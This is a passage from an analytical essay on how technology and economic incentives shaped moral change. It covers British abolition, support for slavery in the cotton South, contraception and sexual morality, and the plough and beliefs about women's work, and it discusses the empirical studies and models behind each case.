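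Haskell listed four conditions for feeling obliged to help: people must hold a moral rule in favour of helping strangers, see themselves as somehow involved in the harm, know a way to stop it, and find that way familiar enough that failing to use it looks like a lapse. The moral rule was ancient, but he argued that markets supplied much of the rest, because merchants who made contracts across an ocean had to keep promises to people they would never meet and think about the remote effects of their actions. His account is a detailed version of Swierstra's point that "can sometimes implies ought".

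The sugar boycott of 1791–92 fits this pattern well because it gave shoppers an easy way to act against slavery. Campaigners told tea drinkers that buying sugar sustained the slave trade, and Thomas Clarkson, the movement's chief organiser, estimated that 300,000 people gave it up.

The Dutch case fits the commercial explanation of abolition badly. The Dutch had some of the most developed markets in Europe and a slave empire, yet they produced almost no popular movement against slavery and did not free the slaves in their Caribbean colonies until 1863. Commerce may have helped cause abolition in Britain, but something else must have contributed too.

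Haskell was arguing against the historian David Brion Davis. According to Sinha's *The Problem of Abolition in the Age of Capitalism*, Davis contended that antislavery ideas indirectly made wage work and early capitalism look legitimate. A mill owner who denounced slavery in Jamaica could think of his own workers as free because nobody owned them, however long they worked each day. Pleasants describes an influence in the other direction, with wage labour making antislavery possible. Both accounts could be true, since a practice tends to look good when it is the alternative to an evil.

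### How much depended on accident

In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown puts much more weight on politics. Before the 1770s, he says, almost everyone in the British Empire except the enslaved benefited from slavery and kept quiet about it. Then Britain and its American colonies fell out. American patriots blamed British merchants for the slave trade, and the British blamed American planters for slavery. Little changed at first, but the quarrel had turned slavery into a political issue that reformers could use after the war.

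Abolitionists had many reasons to campaign against slavery. Quakers wanted to show what set them apart from their neighbours. Clarkson was in his mid-twenties and looking for a way to make his name. Brown suspects that every abolitionist, except perhaps the Quaker teacher Anthony Benezet, had some other purpose that mattered to them at least as much as abolition, though he doesn't think this made them insincere. Kaufmann and Pape similarly find that the religious Dissenters (Protestants outside the Church of England) at the core of the movement wanted above all to root out corruption at home, and that they won when a mainstream faction in Parliament needed their support.

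Brown also stresses that people often think something is wrong without acting on it. He compares slavery to eating meat, which he thinks people know is cruel but do anyway. Many Britons were horrified by what they learned about the slave trade but did nothing. The movement against the trade began while it was flourishing, and Brown sees nothing in economic development that made the movement likely to succeed. He thinks that slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century, even with industrial machinery, and that no country abolished it independently of British example or force.

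As Brown acknowledges, nobody can test what would have happened without the abolitionists. Haiti is an obvious exception to his last claim, and several northern American states had begun to abolish slavery before the London committee first met. But he does seem to have shown that an available alternative was not enough by itself, and that somebody also needed a reason to take up the issue at a time when powerful people could gain from listening.

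### Resistance, and what emancipation taught

Enslaved people could see that slavery was dispensable without the example of a prosperous wage economy. They ran away, founded hidden settlements and sometimes killed their owners, although the penalties included mutilation and death. In Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, rebels rose in 1791, destroyed the richest slave colony in the Americas and founded a state without slavery in 1804. The former slaves Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano published books against slavery in London in the 1780s, and Sinha criticises Davis for largely leaving such writers out of his history of the period.

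Resistance changed the options of free people as well. At Christmas 1831 as many as 60,000 enslaved people in Jamaica took part in a strike that became a revolt, and the authorities executed more than 300 of them. When Parliament debated emancipation in 1833, members could no longer assume that things would stay as they were if they didn't free the slaves. They had to consider what it would take to hold the islands down by force. Revolts could also hinder abolition, because slaveholders elsewhere pointed to Haiti as proof that emancipation meant massacre. Historians still disagree about which effect was greater. Davis came to think that others had exaggerated the part revolts played in abolition, while Sinha thinks he gave them too little weight.

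Emancipation then provided new evidence. Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, argues that societies can discover better norms through "experiments in living", in which they try those norms out, and abolition is one of her examples. British ministers used similar language, and the colonial secretary, Edward Stanley, spoke of a "mighty experiment". Defenders of slavery had predicted violence and idleness, but the violence did not come. In Barbados and Antigua, where planters owned nearly all the land, freed people mostly went on working the estates and sugar production held up. In Jamaica, where land was available, many moved to plots of their own and production fell steeply.

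American slaveholders judged the experiment by the colonies' sugar production and concluded that emancipation had failed. Abolitionists judged it by the lives of the freed families, who had their own houses, churches and gardens, and concluded that it had worked. Anderson's other method of moral discovery, reducing bias, matters here because the planters who called emancipation a failure had lost money from it.

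The order of events also raises a problem for Pleasants. Parliament voted to free the slaves before anyone had shown that large Caribbean sugar estates could run on wage labour. Wage labour at home may have persuaded voters, without proof, that the estates could use it too.

### Cotton and the "positive good"

In the American South, the cotton gin changed people's options in slavery's favour. Upland cotton has short fibres that cling to the seeds, and a person might clean a pound a day by hand. Eli Whitney's gin of 1793 pulled the fibres through slots too narrow for the seeds, so one worker turning a crank could clean about 50 pounds a day.

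The cotton gin saved labour in cleaning cotton, which raised the value of labour at every other stage of production. Suppose that growing and picking enough cotton for 50 pounds of fibre takes 25 days, and cleaning it takes another 50 days by hand or one day with a gin. The gin cuts the total from 75 days to 26, so each day's work yields nearly three times as much cotton. If cotton sold for close to its old price, a planter would pay far more for someone he could force to do that work. Between 1790 and 1860, American cotton production grew from a few thousand bales a year to about four million, and the enslaved population grew from about 700,000 to nearly four million.

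The mule and the spinning jenny raised Lancashire's demand for cotton, and the cotton gin let southern planters meet it. Together the three machines helped slavery grow for some seventy years, although Marx and Engels thought the mule and the jenny were necessary for ending it.

Southerners also changed how they defended slavery. Many leaders of the revolutionary generation had called it a necessary evil. In 1820 Thomas Jefferson, a slaveholder, compared it to holding a wolf by the ear, since one could neither hold on to the animal nor safely let it go. In 1837 Senator John C. Calhoun of South Carolina told the Senate that slavery was "a positive good". Like Aristotle, he claimed that it benefited the enslaved as well as their owners. Cognitive dissonance theory would predict this move from regret to pride in people who were doing more and more of something they had been uneasy about.

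But other things besides cotton changed in the more than forty years between Whitney's gin and Calhoun's speech. In 1831, Nat Turner led a slave revolt in Virginia and William Lloyd Garrison founded an abolitionist newspaper in Boston. Slaveholders who had once faced little organised criticism now faced a great deal, and calling slavery a "necessary evil" was a weak reply to critics who denied that it was necessary. Comparing places where slavery became more profitable with places where it became less so would help separate the effect of profit from the effects of these other changes.

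### Cotton, wheat and votes

The economists Masera and Rosenberg (2020) made that comparison within the South in *Tell Me What You Grow, and I'll Tell You What You Think*. The title comes from a remark that Mark Twain remembered hearing from an enslaved man in Missouri around 1850, roughly that you can tell a man's opinions from where he gets his corn bread. Masera and Rosenberg ask whether white southerners gave slavery less political support when it became less profitable where they lived.

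They start by dividing the amount of cotton each county's land could produce by the amount of wheat it could produce. Cotton needs a lot of work at two times of the year, so it was profitable to own slaves all year round. Wheat needs many workers for only a short time, and a farmer could hire them. The higher a county's ratio of cotton to wheat, the greater the advantage of using slaves there.

Between 1810 and 1860 the settled area of the South tripled, and the best cotton land was in the west. A county could therefore face much more competition even though its soil hardly changed. For each county and census year, Masera and Rosenberg add up the area of all the inhabited southern counties whose ratio is at least as high. Suppose that for one county this total was 100,000 square kilometres in 1810 and 1.1 million in 1860. That county would have fallen far down the ranking. Its slaves would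 have produced more in Mississippi, so its slaveholders would have had a reason to sell them or take them there.

This is useful because people in an old eastern county had little control over how much good cotton land settlers opened up a thousand miles away. Masera and Rosenberg follow each county over time, and allow for changes that affected a whole region in a given year and for changes linked to distance from the North. The median county slipped by a million square kilometres over the half-century. A slip of that size went with these changes:

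- The enslaved share of the population fell by 11 to 15 percentage points.
- Support for slavery in votes on the subject in Congress fell by about 15 points.
- The Democratic share of the vote, the Democrats being the more pro-slavery party, fell by about 12 points in presidential elections and 11 in elections for governor.

They also collected some 90,000 issues of 282 southern newspapers and counted words related to slavery. They classed 79 papers as pro-slavery, 60 as partisan but not pro-slavery, and 125 as non-partisan, a total of 264. They expected papers to keep their party affiliation but choose topics to suit local readers. Where slavery's advantage declined, pro-slavery papers wrote about slavery less, by about 60% for the median area of circulation, while papers with other affiliations wrote about it more. Neither group changed how often it used words such as "work", "tax" or "dollar",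 so the papers had not simply become longer or shorter.

Masera and Rosenberg estimate that slaveholders moving west and taking their votes with them explains at most about 30% of the fall in the Democratic presidential vote in the 1830s. In that decade, a slip of a million square kilometres went with a fall of 10.6 points in the share of households that owned slaves. Those households had about 1.1 times as many voters as others, so their departure could have removed at most 10.6 × 1.1, or about 11.7, of the 36.4 points by which the vote fell, which is 32%. Slaveholders' migration explains more of the movement of enslaved people, up to about 70%. Masera and Rosenberg attribute the relocation of 800,000 enslaved people between 1810 and 1860 to these changes in agriculture. If slaveholders who moved took at most 70% of them along, traders must have sold many of the rest away from the places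 where they lived.

The calculation covers only one decade and only slaveholders, although poorer whites also moved and may have had different politics from those who stayed. The Democratic vote is also an imperfect measure of support for slavery, because cotton exporters had another reason to back the party, which opposed high tariffs. The congressional votes are better evidence of that support because they were about slavery itself. Still, the study makes a good case that profit affected white southerners' political support for slavery.

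### Votes without beliefs

It may not have affected their moral beliefs, if Masera and Rosenberg's own explanation is right. In *Slavocracy* (2021), the latest version of their study, Masera and Rosenberg favour patronage as the explanation. Plantations brought money to white wage labourers nearby and gave planters the means to control local politics. On this view, a labourer might vote for the planter's candidate while the planter employed him, and vote the other way once the planter had left for Mississippi, without ever changing his mind about slavery.

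This is plausible because votes were not secret. Virginians called out their votes in public, and voters in other states handed in printed party tickets that bystanders could recognise, so an employer or creditor could easily find out how a man had voted. History News Network reports that nearly all southern whites held racist views but that they differed a good deal over slavery, especially those with little money, most of whom could see they would never own slaves. If many poor whites already had doubts, removing the pressure on them would be enough to change an election.

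The evidence on wages is harder to interpret. Masera and Rosenberg found higher wages in plantation counties and see this as a benefit that planters could offer. Bleakley and Rhode (2024), in *The Economic Effects of American Slavery*, compared land on either side of the border between free and slave states in 1860 and also found higher wages on the slave side. But they conclude that free workers disliked living in a slave society and had to be paid more to live there. If the higher wages only made up for that dislike, they gave free workers little reason to be grateful to the planters.

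Patronage also doesn't easily explain what happened after the Civil War. According to ProMarket's *American Slaveholders Lost Their Wealth but Kept Their Political Power* (2026), among southerners who were equally rich in 1860, those who had owned more slaves lost more of their wealth by 1870. If their money had controlled local politics, their influence should have shrunk with it, but they kept their power. Perhaps family names, offices and habits of deference sustained it, or perhaps more of their neighbours agreed with them than the patronage explanation implies.

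One result does hint at a change in norms. Masera and Rosenberg find that the number of free Black people rose by about 30% for a slip of a million square kilometres. In 1858 a newspaper in Jackson, Mississippi, called a free Black person "a violation of the unerring laws of nature", and if that attitude weakened where slavery paid less, more free Black people might have been able to live there. But owners may have freed enslaved people simply because they were worth less, and free Black families may have preferred places with fewer planters. Private letters, wills and church records from the same counties would be better evidence of what white southerners believed, since a man writing his will, for example, had less reason to please his employer.

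### Whose options count

Pleasants's explanation requires slavery to have had a feasible alternative, but whether it had one depends on whose gains and losses one counts. *The Economic Geography of American Slavery* (Allen, Chen and Naidu, 2025) models the American economy in 1860. In the model, slaveholders force enslaved people to work more than they would choose to, keep what they produce, and decide where they live and what work they do. Removing slavery from the model raised the welfare of the enslaved by about 1,200%, lowered that of free workers by 0.7%, and eliminated the slaveholders' profit. Total output rose by 9.1%, because freed people left farming for manufacturing and services and many moved to the North.

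Most freed people stayed in the South until the twentieth century, often in debt to landlords and under threat of violence, so their gains were surely smaller than in the model. Still, the model's results favour freedom so heavily that the exact figures hardly matter. Freedom had been feasible all along by any measure that gave the enslaved the same weight as everyone else. It looked infeasible only because lawmakers left the enslaved out of the calculation.

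A loss of 0.7% for free workers is too small to explain why so many white southerners who owned no slaves defended slavery, and eventually fought for a government founded to protect it. Slaveholders were certain to lose the price of the people they owned, but planters who owned land may have had less at stake than they thought. Bleakley and Rhode found lower farm values and emptier land on the slave side of the border, which suggests that abolition need not have hurt planters as landowners, at least in that region.

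Freed people's choices show that they valued time away from work. The economic historians Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch estimated that after emancipation the rural Black population of the cotton South worked between 28% and 37% fewer hours per head. Many women left the fields for part of the year, and children worked less. Planters complained of a labour shortage, and the statistics record the reduction in hours as a loss of cotton output.

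## Contraception and sexual morality

Since 1972 the General Social Survey has asked a representative sample of American adults what they think of sex before marriage. The possible answers are "always wrong", "almost always wrong", "wrong only sometimes" and "not wrong at all" (Reason, 2015). The share choosing "not wrong at all" rose from 29% in the early 1970s to 42% in the 1980s and 1990s, 49% in the 2000s and 58% in 2010–12, according to *Changes in American Adults' Sexual Behavior and Attitudes, 1972–2012* (Twenge, Sherman and Wells, 2015).

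Behaviour had started to change long before. *From Shame to Game in One Hundred Years* (Fernández-Villaverde, Greenwood and Guner, 2014) reports that only 6% of American women in 1900 had had premarital sex by age 19. By 1968 about 40% had, yet only 15% of women thought premarital sex was not wrong or wrong only sometimes. By 1983 the two figures were 73% and 45%. The gap is partly due to age, because the first figure describes 19-year-olds and the second describes women of all ages, many of whom had grown up under stricter rules.

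In Medical Xpress' *Changing attitudes about sex* (2015), Twenge attributes most of the later change to differences between generations, which suggests that people form their views about sex while young. But new generations can hardly explain the whole rise between 1968 and 1983. About a third of women who were adults in 1983 had been under 18 in 1968. If all of them had held a permissive view and the share among older women had stayed at 15%, the total would have been about 43%. Some of the younger women surely disapproved, so some older women had probably changed their minds.

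Americans did not become more accepting of extramarital sex, although contraception makes that safer too. This makes sense if people objected to premarital sex mainly because it could produce a child with no father to support it, and to adultery mainly because it breaks a promise. However, acceptance of sex between people of the same sex also rose, and contraception can't explain that directly. In *Americans salute sexual freedom, but still frown on extramarital affairs*, Twenge attributes the changes to growing individualism, and also mentions changing religious beliefs and later marriage, which gives people more years to have sex while single.

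### Why parents might teach less shame

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues argue that contraception changed sexual morality largely by changing what parents, churches and states had to gain from teaching shame. In their model, a teenage girl weighs the pleasure of sex against what she expects to lose by it. If she has a child outside marriage, she will earn less and probably marry a man who earns less. She will also feel ashamed, though not as much if many of her friends are having sex too. She has sex if

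pleasure > f × (C + S − P)

- f is the chance that she becomes pregnant during her teenage years if she has sex.
- C is the cost of a birth to her later income and marriage.
- S is the shame her parents have taught her to feel about such a birth.
- P is the relief from shame that she gets from her friends' behaviour.

Boys have almost no role in the model, because they can walk away.

Instilling shame takes time and effort, and parents decide how much to instil. They want to protect their daughter's future standard of living. They don't object to sex itself, and they give no weight to her enjoyment of it. By contrast, parents in Bisin and Verdier's model want their children to share their own trait.

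Better contraception makes instilling shame less worthwhile in two ways. A girl feels the shame only if she has a child, so it deters her less from having sex when pregnancy is unlikely. And when shame does deter her, it is less likely to prevent a birth, because she probably would not have become pregnant anyway. Since both effects depend on the chance of pregnancy, f, the benefit of a little more shame depends on f².

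Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues put the yearly failure rate of contraception at 72% in 1900 and 28% in 2002. These rates are high because they include couples who used nothing. They also assume that a girl is sexually active all year, whereas teenage relationships tend to be short. The model therefore treats her as active for 13% of the time over six years, which gives these chances of pregnancy:

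- 1900: 1 − (1 − 0.72 × 0.13)⁶ ≈ 0.45
- 2002: 1 − (1 − 0.28 × 0.13)⁶ ≈ 0.20

The other numbers in this example are invented. Let C be 10, S be 4 and P be 1. Suppose parents value avoiding a birth at 50, and each extra point of pleasure needed to justify the risk deters 10 girls in 100. The parents are considering whether to raise S from 4 to 5, which would take 0.5 in effort.

| | 1900 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|
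| Chance of pregnancy | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Pleasure needed to justify the risk, when S is 4 | 5.85 | 2.6 |
| Girls put off by the extra shame, per 100 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Births prevented, per 100 girls | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Value to the parents of each girl | 1.0 | 0.2 |

In 1900, the benefit of the extra shame is twice the effort parents put into instilling it. In 2002, the benefit is less than half the effort, so they don't bother. The chance of pregnancy has fallen by a little more than half, but the ratio of benefit to effort has fallen by four-fifths.

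The parents care about their daughter's prospects as much as before, so in the terms of the village example, only their verdict has changed. But she grows up with different feelings about having a child outside marriage, so a change of verdict in one generation can lead to a change of values in the next.

The benefit to parents of instilling shame may not fall this smoothly. As sex becomes safer, more girls may be nearly undecided about whether to have it, so a little shame sways more of them. In the simulation by Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues, this roughly cancelled the effect of lower risk for most of the century, so parents' efforts stayed about the same until the 1980s and then dropped quickly. The simulated drop comes late, since the share of women with permissive views had already tripled between 1968 and 1983.

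### The interest of church and state

Churches and governments had their own reason to discourage births outside marriage, because they often paid for the children. An English statute of 1610 sent a "lewd woman" to a house of correction for a year if the parish might have to support her child. In eighteenth-century Ireland, some churchwardens employed a "lifter" to collect abandoned babies and leave them in the next parish. One lifter moved 27 babies in a year, and seven died in her care.

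Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues add these institutions to the model, where they can make parents feel disgraced if a daughter has a child outside marriage. The institutions try to limit such births without using too many resources. Unlike a single family, they can change how a girl's friends behave. As contraception improves, they too have less reason to stigmatise sex.

The law became milder at roughly the expected time. In 1968 the US Supreme Court began to strike down rules that disadvantaged children born outside marriage, and several European countries made similar reforms over the next few years. In 1971 the German Protestant Church suggested that couples who intended to marry could decide for themselves whether to have sex. But the Catholic Church still forbids nearly all contraception, even though its members have access to the same methods as everyone else.

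Saving public money was probably only one motive for the older punishments. In Essex County, Massachusetts, 53% of criminal cases between 1700 and 1785 were against single people for fornication or against married couples who had a child before their wedding. Married couples could usually support their own children, so prosecuting these couples saved the public little. The courts may have wanted to deter others, or may simply have believed the couples had sinned.

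### How well the model fits

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues chose the model's settings to match the United States around 2000, then simulated the century using their estimates of how contraception had improved. The table gives the share of young women who had premarital sex by age 19.

| | 1900 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 6% | 75% |
| Model with parents only | 26% | 64% |
| Model with church and state | 17% | 64% |

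The match for 2002 is a weak test of the model, because the model was fitted to a survey that put the share at about 65%. That figure is lower than 75% because the survey included women who had been teenagers in earlier decades. For 1900, the model predicts far too much premarital sex, and adding church and state to the model removes only about half of the excess.

The model explains why births outside marriage rose as contraception improved. With parents only, 26% of girls have sex in 1900 and 45% of those become pregnant, which is about 12% of all girls. In 2002, 64% have sex and 20% of those become pregnant, which is about 13% of all girls. The risk of pregnancy for each sexually active girl fell by more than half, but the share of girls having sex more than doubled.

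The simulation also separates the effect of safer sex from the effect of weaker shame. If parents had gone on teaching as much shame as they did in 1900, 53% of girls would still have had sex by the end. So 27 points of the 38-point rise would have happened anyway, and the other 11 depended on parents teaching less shame. Friends made little difference, since without their influence the final figure would have been 61% instead of 64%.

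The model reveals less about moral beliefs than its title suggests, because it has no separate measure of approval. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues assume that the share of a generation who have premarital sex is a fair guide to the share who approve of it, and they average this over the three generations alive at any time. Attitudes in the model therefore lag behind behaviour automatically, because the average still includes older women. There is also some reason to doubt the assumption. Ryne Sherman, who worked with Twenge on the attitude survey, reports through Florida Atlantic University that Millennials are no more promiscuous than earlier generations, although generational change has made Americans more permissive.

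There is better evidence that shame affects behaviour. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues used a survey of American teenagers in which the same girls were interviewed in the mid-1990s and again about two years later. They combined answers to eleven questions about shame, worry over pregnancy, and religion into one shame score. Among girls who had not yet had sex, those who scored one standard deviation lower were about 5 percentage points more likely to start. But a girl who already expected to have sex soon might have felt less ashamed for that reason, so some of the influence may run the other way.

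A thought experiment in the paper suggests a stronger test. A girl grows up in a country where contraception is poor, then moves at about 15 to one where it is good. She faces the same risk as the girls there, but her parents taught her a level of shame suited to the higher risk in her old country. The model predicts that she will be less likely to have sex than girls born in the new country and more likely than those who stayed in the old one. Data on real migrants would be harder to interpret, because their parents may differ from their new neighbours in religion and in many other ways.

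### What the pill changed

The pill itself plays a small part in this model, because few teenagers used it. Other economists have tried to measure its effect on slightly older women, using differences between American states. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the pill as a contraceptive in 1960, but unmarried women under 21 usually needed a parent's consent to get it. States began to drop this requirement in the late 1960s, mostly by lowering the age of legal adulthood. They did so mainly because the Vietnam War made it hard to defend drafting men at 18 while denying them the vote. Researchers could therefore compare women of the same age whose access to the pill differed between states for reasons that had little to do with sex.

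In 1969 an 18-year-old woman could legally get the pill without her parents' consent in nine states, and by 1971 in 30. *The Power of the Pill* (Goldin and Katz, 2002) found that unmarried teenagers were about a third more likely to have used the pill in states with the most permissive laws, and that female college graduates from states that gave early access were two percentage points less likely to marry before 23. *More Power to the Pill* (Bailey, 2006) reported that early access made women much less likely to have a first child before 22 and more likely to have paid work in their late twenties.

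Both results about family life have since weakened. Bailey (2009), in *Erratum and Addendum*, found coding errors in the earlier paper, and correcting them cut the estimated effect on first births from 7–9 percentage points to about 1. Myers (2012), in *Power of the pill or power of abortion?*, used statutes, court rulings and newspapers to check when each state had changed its law. Earlier researchers had disagreed about the date in 35 states. With the corrected dates, the effect on marriage that Goldin and Katz had reported disappeared.

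Myers found much larger effects for abortion, which became legal in a few states around 1970 and nationwide in 1973. Legal abortion reduced the share of women who gave birth before 19 by 2.8 percentage points and the share who married before 19 by 4.1 points. Where minors could consent to an abortion themselves, the reductions were 5.0 and 5.5 points. The pill did seem to delay some births in places where women could not easily travel to another state for an abortion. Bailey still finds that the pill had an effect of 2 to 3 points among women born in the 1940s, most of whom were too old for legal abortion to have affected whether they had a child before 21.

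The pill may have had more influence on sex than on marriage. Myers found that 35% of women born in 1950 had had sex before 18, compared with 47% of those born in 1955. The share who had used family planning services by that age also rose by 12 percentage points, from 12% to 24%. A rough calculation shows how teenage sex could become more common with little effect on pregnancies. Among women born in 1945, 31% had had sex before 18, and Myers estimates that a sexually active teenager had a 63% chance of pregnancy in her first year of having sex. For women born in 1955, the figures were 47% and 49%. Multiplying each pair gives a rough estimate of the share of all women who became pregnant this way, which is 20% for the first group and 23% for the second.

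In the published version, *The Power of Abortion Policy* (2017), Myers concludes that the pill probably fuelled the sexual revolution, while access to abortion allowed many women to put off marriage and motherhood. The evidence for the pill's effect is weaker. The survey data on sex did not identify women's states, so Myers could not compare states with and without early access to the pill. The only evidence is that the pill and the sexual revolution arrived together, in years when much else was changing.

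In *Power of the Pill?*, Deneault (2024) used Myers's dates to test whether early access helped women finish college or choose subjects dominated by men. A standard method suggested that the pill increased graduation, but newer methods, designed for laws that take effect at different times, did not confirm it. The effects of abortion laws were also hard to isolate because women's education in the affected states was already changing before the laws did. These findings are a reason to be more cautious about Myers's results, but they don't overturn them, because Deneault did not study marriage or births.

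None of these studies measured what women thought was right. A woman who takes the pill may still believe that she should have waited, and one who marries at 26 may have disapproved of sex before marriage all along. Researchers could look for an effect on belief by comparing how people who grew up in states with early and late access answered the General Social Survey's question. But the effect might be hard to see, since most states changed their laws within a few years of one another and people everywhere watched the same television.

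### Moral aims behind the technology

The pill exists partly because some people already held unconventional moral views. Margaret Sanger, who believed that women had a right to decide whether to become mothers, broke the law in 1916 to open the first birth control clinic in the United States. In 1950 she persuaded the heiress Katharine Dexter McCormick to fund research on an oral contraceptive. Three years later McCormick promised the biologist Gregory Pincus enough money to finish the work.

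A person could want wives to be able to space their children and still think that unmarried people should not have sex. The pill may later have encouraged acceptance of sex outside marriage, but married women were the first to take it up in large numbers. By 1965, when few single women could get it, 41% of married women under 30 who used contraception were on the pill.

Moral beliefs also kept many people from getting contraceptives after the technology existed. In 1873 Congress passed the Comstock Law against obscene material and contraceptives, and many states passed similar laws. Twenty-two states still had some general ban on selling contraceptives in 1960, and Massachusetts banned sales to unmarried people until the Supreme Court overturned its law in 1972.

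Contraception is hard to treat as an outside cause of changing sexual morality, because moral views also affect who uses it. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues count wider use as part of technological progress, and they report that the share of teenagers using some method doubled from 40% to 80% over the century. Better information was one reason, but a girl is also more likely to visit a clinic, and a boy to buy condoms, if neither expects to be disgraced for it. Some of the fall in the failure rate may therefore be a result of the moral change they use it to explain.

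Another difficulty is that premarital sex seems to have become more common long before the pill. In interviews published in 1953, the biologist Alfred Kinsey found that, among women still unmarried at 25, 14% of those born before 1900 had had sex, compared with 36% of those born in the following decade. The second group reached their twenties around the 1920s. Kinsey relied on volunteers, so the exact percentages are doubtful, but the difference is probably too large to be due only to who volunteered. Condoms and diaphragms were improving by then, which might help explain it. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues can't settle the question, because they had no failure rates for the years between 1900 and 1960 and assumed a steady decline from 72% to 59%.

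Japan did not approve the pill for contraception until 1999, but surveys by the broadcaster NHK show that disapproval of sex before marriage had already fallen steeply there since 1973. This is strong evidence against the idea that the pill was necessary for a society to become more permissive. It is much weaker evidence against the broader claim about contraception and abortion, because Japanese couples had other ways to avoid an unwanted birth. They had long relied on condoms, and abortion had been widely available since around 1950.

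### People who decline the option

A new option can affect people who never use it. In 1996 the economists George Akerlof, Janet Yellen and Michael Katz applied this idea to "shotgun" marriages, in which a couple marry because the woman is pregnant. Before the pill and legal abortion, a woman could often refuse to have sex unless the man agreed to marry her if she became pregnant. Men generally accepted this condition because most other women would have set the same one.

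Suppose that eight women in ten become willing to use contraception or have an abortion. They no longer need a man to promise marriage if they become pregnant, so many stop asking for it. The other two object to both for religious reasons and still want the promise, but a man who doesn't want to commit himself can now look elsewhere, so they have to give it up or risk losing him. Their beliefs and their risk of pregnancy haven't changed, but their choices are worse because of what other women have decided.

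Men's sense of obligation may change as well. Once a woman can prevent or end a pregnancy, a man may tell himself that having the child was her decision and that he doesn't have to marry her. The rule that he should marry her protected women who would not use the new methods, and it can lose its force without anyone arguing against it. This could help explain why more children were born outside marriage even as it became easier to avoid having them.

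Myers found that legal abortion reduced shotgun marriages before age 19 by 3.2 percentage points, or by 5.6 where minors could consent. But births fell by similar amounts, which suggests that many of these marriages were prevented by the woman ending the pregnancy rather than by the man refusing to marry her. Comparing states might also miss a change in men's sense of duty, since men in states where abortion was still illegal could learn the new attitude from films, friends or the news.

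Goldin and Katz describe another group who could lose. When the pill made it easier to postpone marriage and train for a profession, women with good career prospects became more attractive as wives. In their model, women with poorer prospects then marry less desirable men than before, even though nothing about them has changed. All men gain, and so do women on average. A woman in the losing group might well condemn the new sexual freedom, and her objection would be as much a response to her options as another woman's approval is.

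## Ploughs, household machines and the morality of who works

In a 1938 Gallup poll, only about a fifth of Americans approved of a married woman earning money if her husband could support her. By 1972 about two-thirds did. Jobs were scarce in 1938, and many people thought a working wife took one from a man with a family, but the economic recovery can hardly explain the whole change. Economists have also linked beliefs about women's work to the plough and to household machines. The plough may have helped create the belief that women belong at home, and household machines may have helped weaken it. If both accounts are right, labour-saving technology can strengthen or weaken the same norm, depending on which work it replaces.

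### Boserup's hypothesis

In 1970 the economist Ester Boserup argued that beliefs about women's work go back to the way people's ancestors farmed. Farming with a hoe or digging stick takes many hours of fairly light work, which a woman can interrupt to look after a child. Ploughing takes strength, to pull the plough or control the animal pulling it, and is dangerous around small children. It also reduces the need for weeding, which was usually women's work. So where people ploughed, men did most of the field work and women worked in and around the house. Boserup thought people came to see this arrangement as natural, and kept seeing it that way after they had stopped farming.

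Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn tested this in *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (2013), using the Ethnographic Atlas, a database describing 1,265 ethnic groups as they lived before industrialisation. Of the 1,156 groups with information on ploughing, 159 used the plough, and women in those groups did less of the farm work. On a scale from 1 (only men farm) to 5 (only women do), the average group scores 3.0, and ploughing lowers the score by about 0.9. In a smaller, more detailed sample, women in groups that ploughed also did less of the planting, tending and harvesting.

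Alesina and colleagues connected this to the present by matching 7,612 living languages to the groups in the Atlas and estimating what share of each country's people had ancestors who ploughed. They then compared people and places, adjusting for present-day income and for how well the ancestors' land suited farming, whether it was tropical, whether the ancestors kept large animals, how densely they settled, and how many levels of political authority they had. The table shows the estimated difference between having only ancestors who ploughed and having none.

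| Who is compared | Outcome | Difference in percentage points | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Women in the labour force | −12.4 | Behaviour |
| Countries | Firms with a woman among the main owners | −15.2 | Behaviour |
| Countries | Seats in parliament held by women | −4.8 | Behaviour |
| People on the same continent | Agree that men have more right to scarce jobs | +19 | Belief |
| People in the same country | Agree that men have more right to scarce jobs | +10 | Belief |
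| Ethnic groups in the same district | Women in the labour force | −4 | Behaviour |

The differences shrink when the people compared live closer together, which suggests that some of the gap between countries has other causes. The 10-point figure is also imprecise, and ancestral ploughing accounts for only about 6% of the variation between countries in women's labour force participation.

One objection is that Europeans ploughed for centuries and now have fairly equal gender roles. Alesina and colleagues reply that Western countries are less exceptional than their inhabitants tend to think. In 2000 the United States ranked 47th of 181 countries for women's participation in the labour force, although it was one of the richest. But the hypothesis can't explain differences within Western Europe, where nearly everyone's ancestors ploughed.

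### Wheat and millet

Societies that already kept women at home may have been readier to adopt the plough. To account for this possibility, Alesina and colleagues used the fact that some crops benefit more from ploughing than others. Farmers growing wheat, barley or rye have to prepare a lot of ground in a short time. Sorghum and millet need less land and tolerate thin, sloping or stony soil, where a plough is of little use. People make flour and porridge from both kinds of cereal, and the yields are similar. Whether land suits wheat or millet depends on soil and climate, not on attitudes towards women.

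Alesina and colleagues therefore predicted who ploughed from how well the ancestors' land suited each kind of crop, a predictor economists call an instrument, and compared women's work across the predicted values. The estimated gap in women's participation grew from 12.4 to 21.6 percentage points. They suggest that the simpler comparison understated the effect because more advanced societies tended to adopt the plough, and their descendants are richer today, which raises women's employment.

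The method works only if the type of crop affects women's work solely through the plough, and the study's figures cast doubt on this. Moving from land unsuited to wheat, barley and rye to land fully suited to them raises the predicted share of ploughing ancestors by 0.74 and lowers women's participation by 10.6 points. This implies that ploughing lowers participation by 10.6/0.74, or about 14 points. The same move for millet and sorghum raises the predicted share by only 0.12, which could be due to chance. If crops mattered only through the plough, this move should lower women's participation by less than 2 points, but participation is 18.9 points higher.

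The two crop measures fail a standard test of whether they give the same result for women's participation, although they pass it for firm ownership and seats in parliament. Some other feature of places that suit millet seems to be associated with more women working. Perhaps millet needs more of the weeding and tending that women did, whatever tool the men used. This makes the 21.6-point estimate much less reliable than it looks, but does not affect the simpler comparisons.

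Those comparisons are also hard to interpret, because neighbouring countries resemble one another in many ways and so aren't independent evidence. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Conley and Kelly (2024) generated pairs of unrelated variables that each varied smoothly across a map. Under a common method that ignores this smoothness, 38% of the pairs appeared significantly related, when only about 5% should have. They then reanalysed 30 studies of history's long-run effects with better corrections, and only two still had a significant result at the usual 5% level. They stress that an effect may exist even when the data are too weak to establish it.

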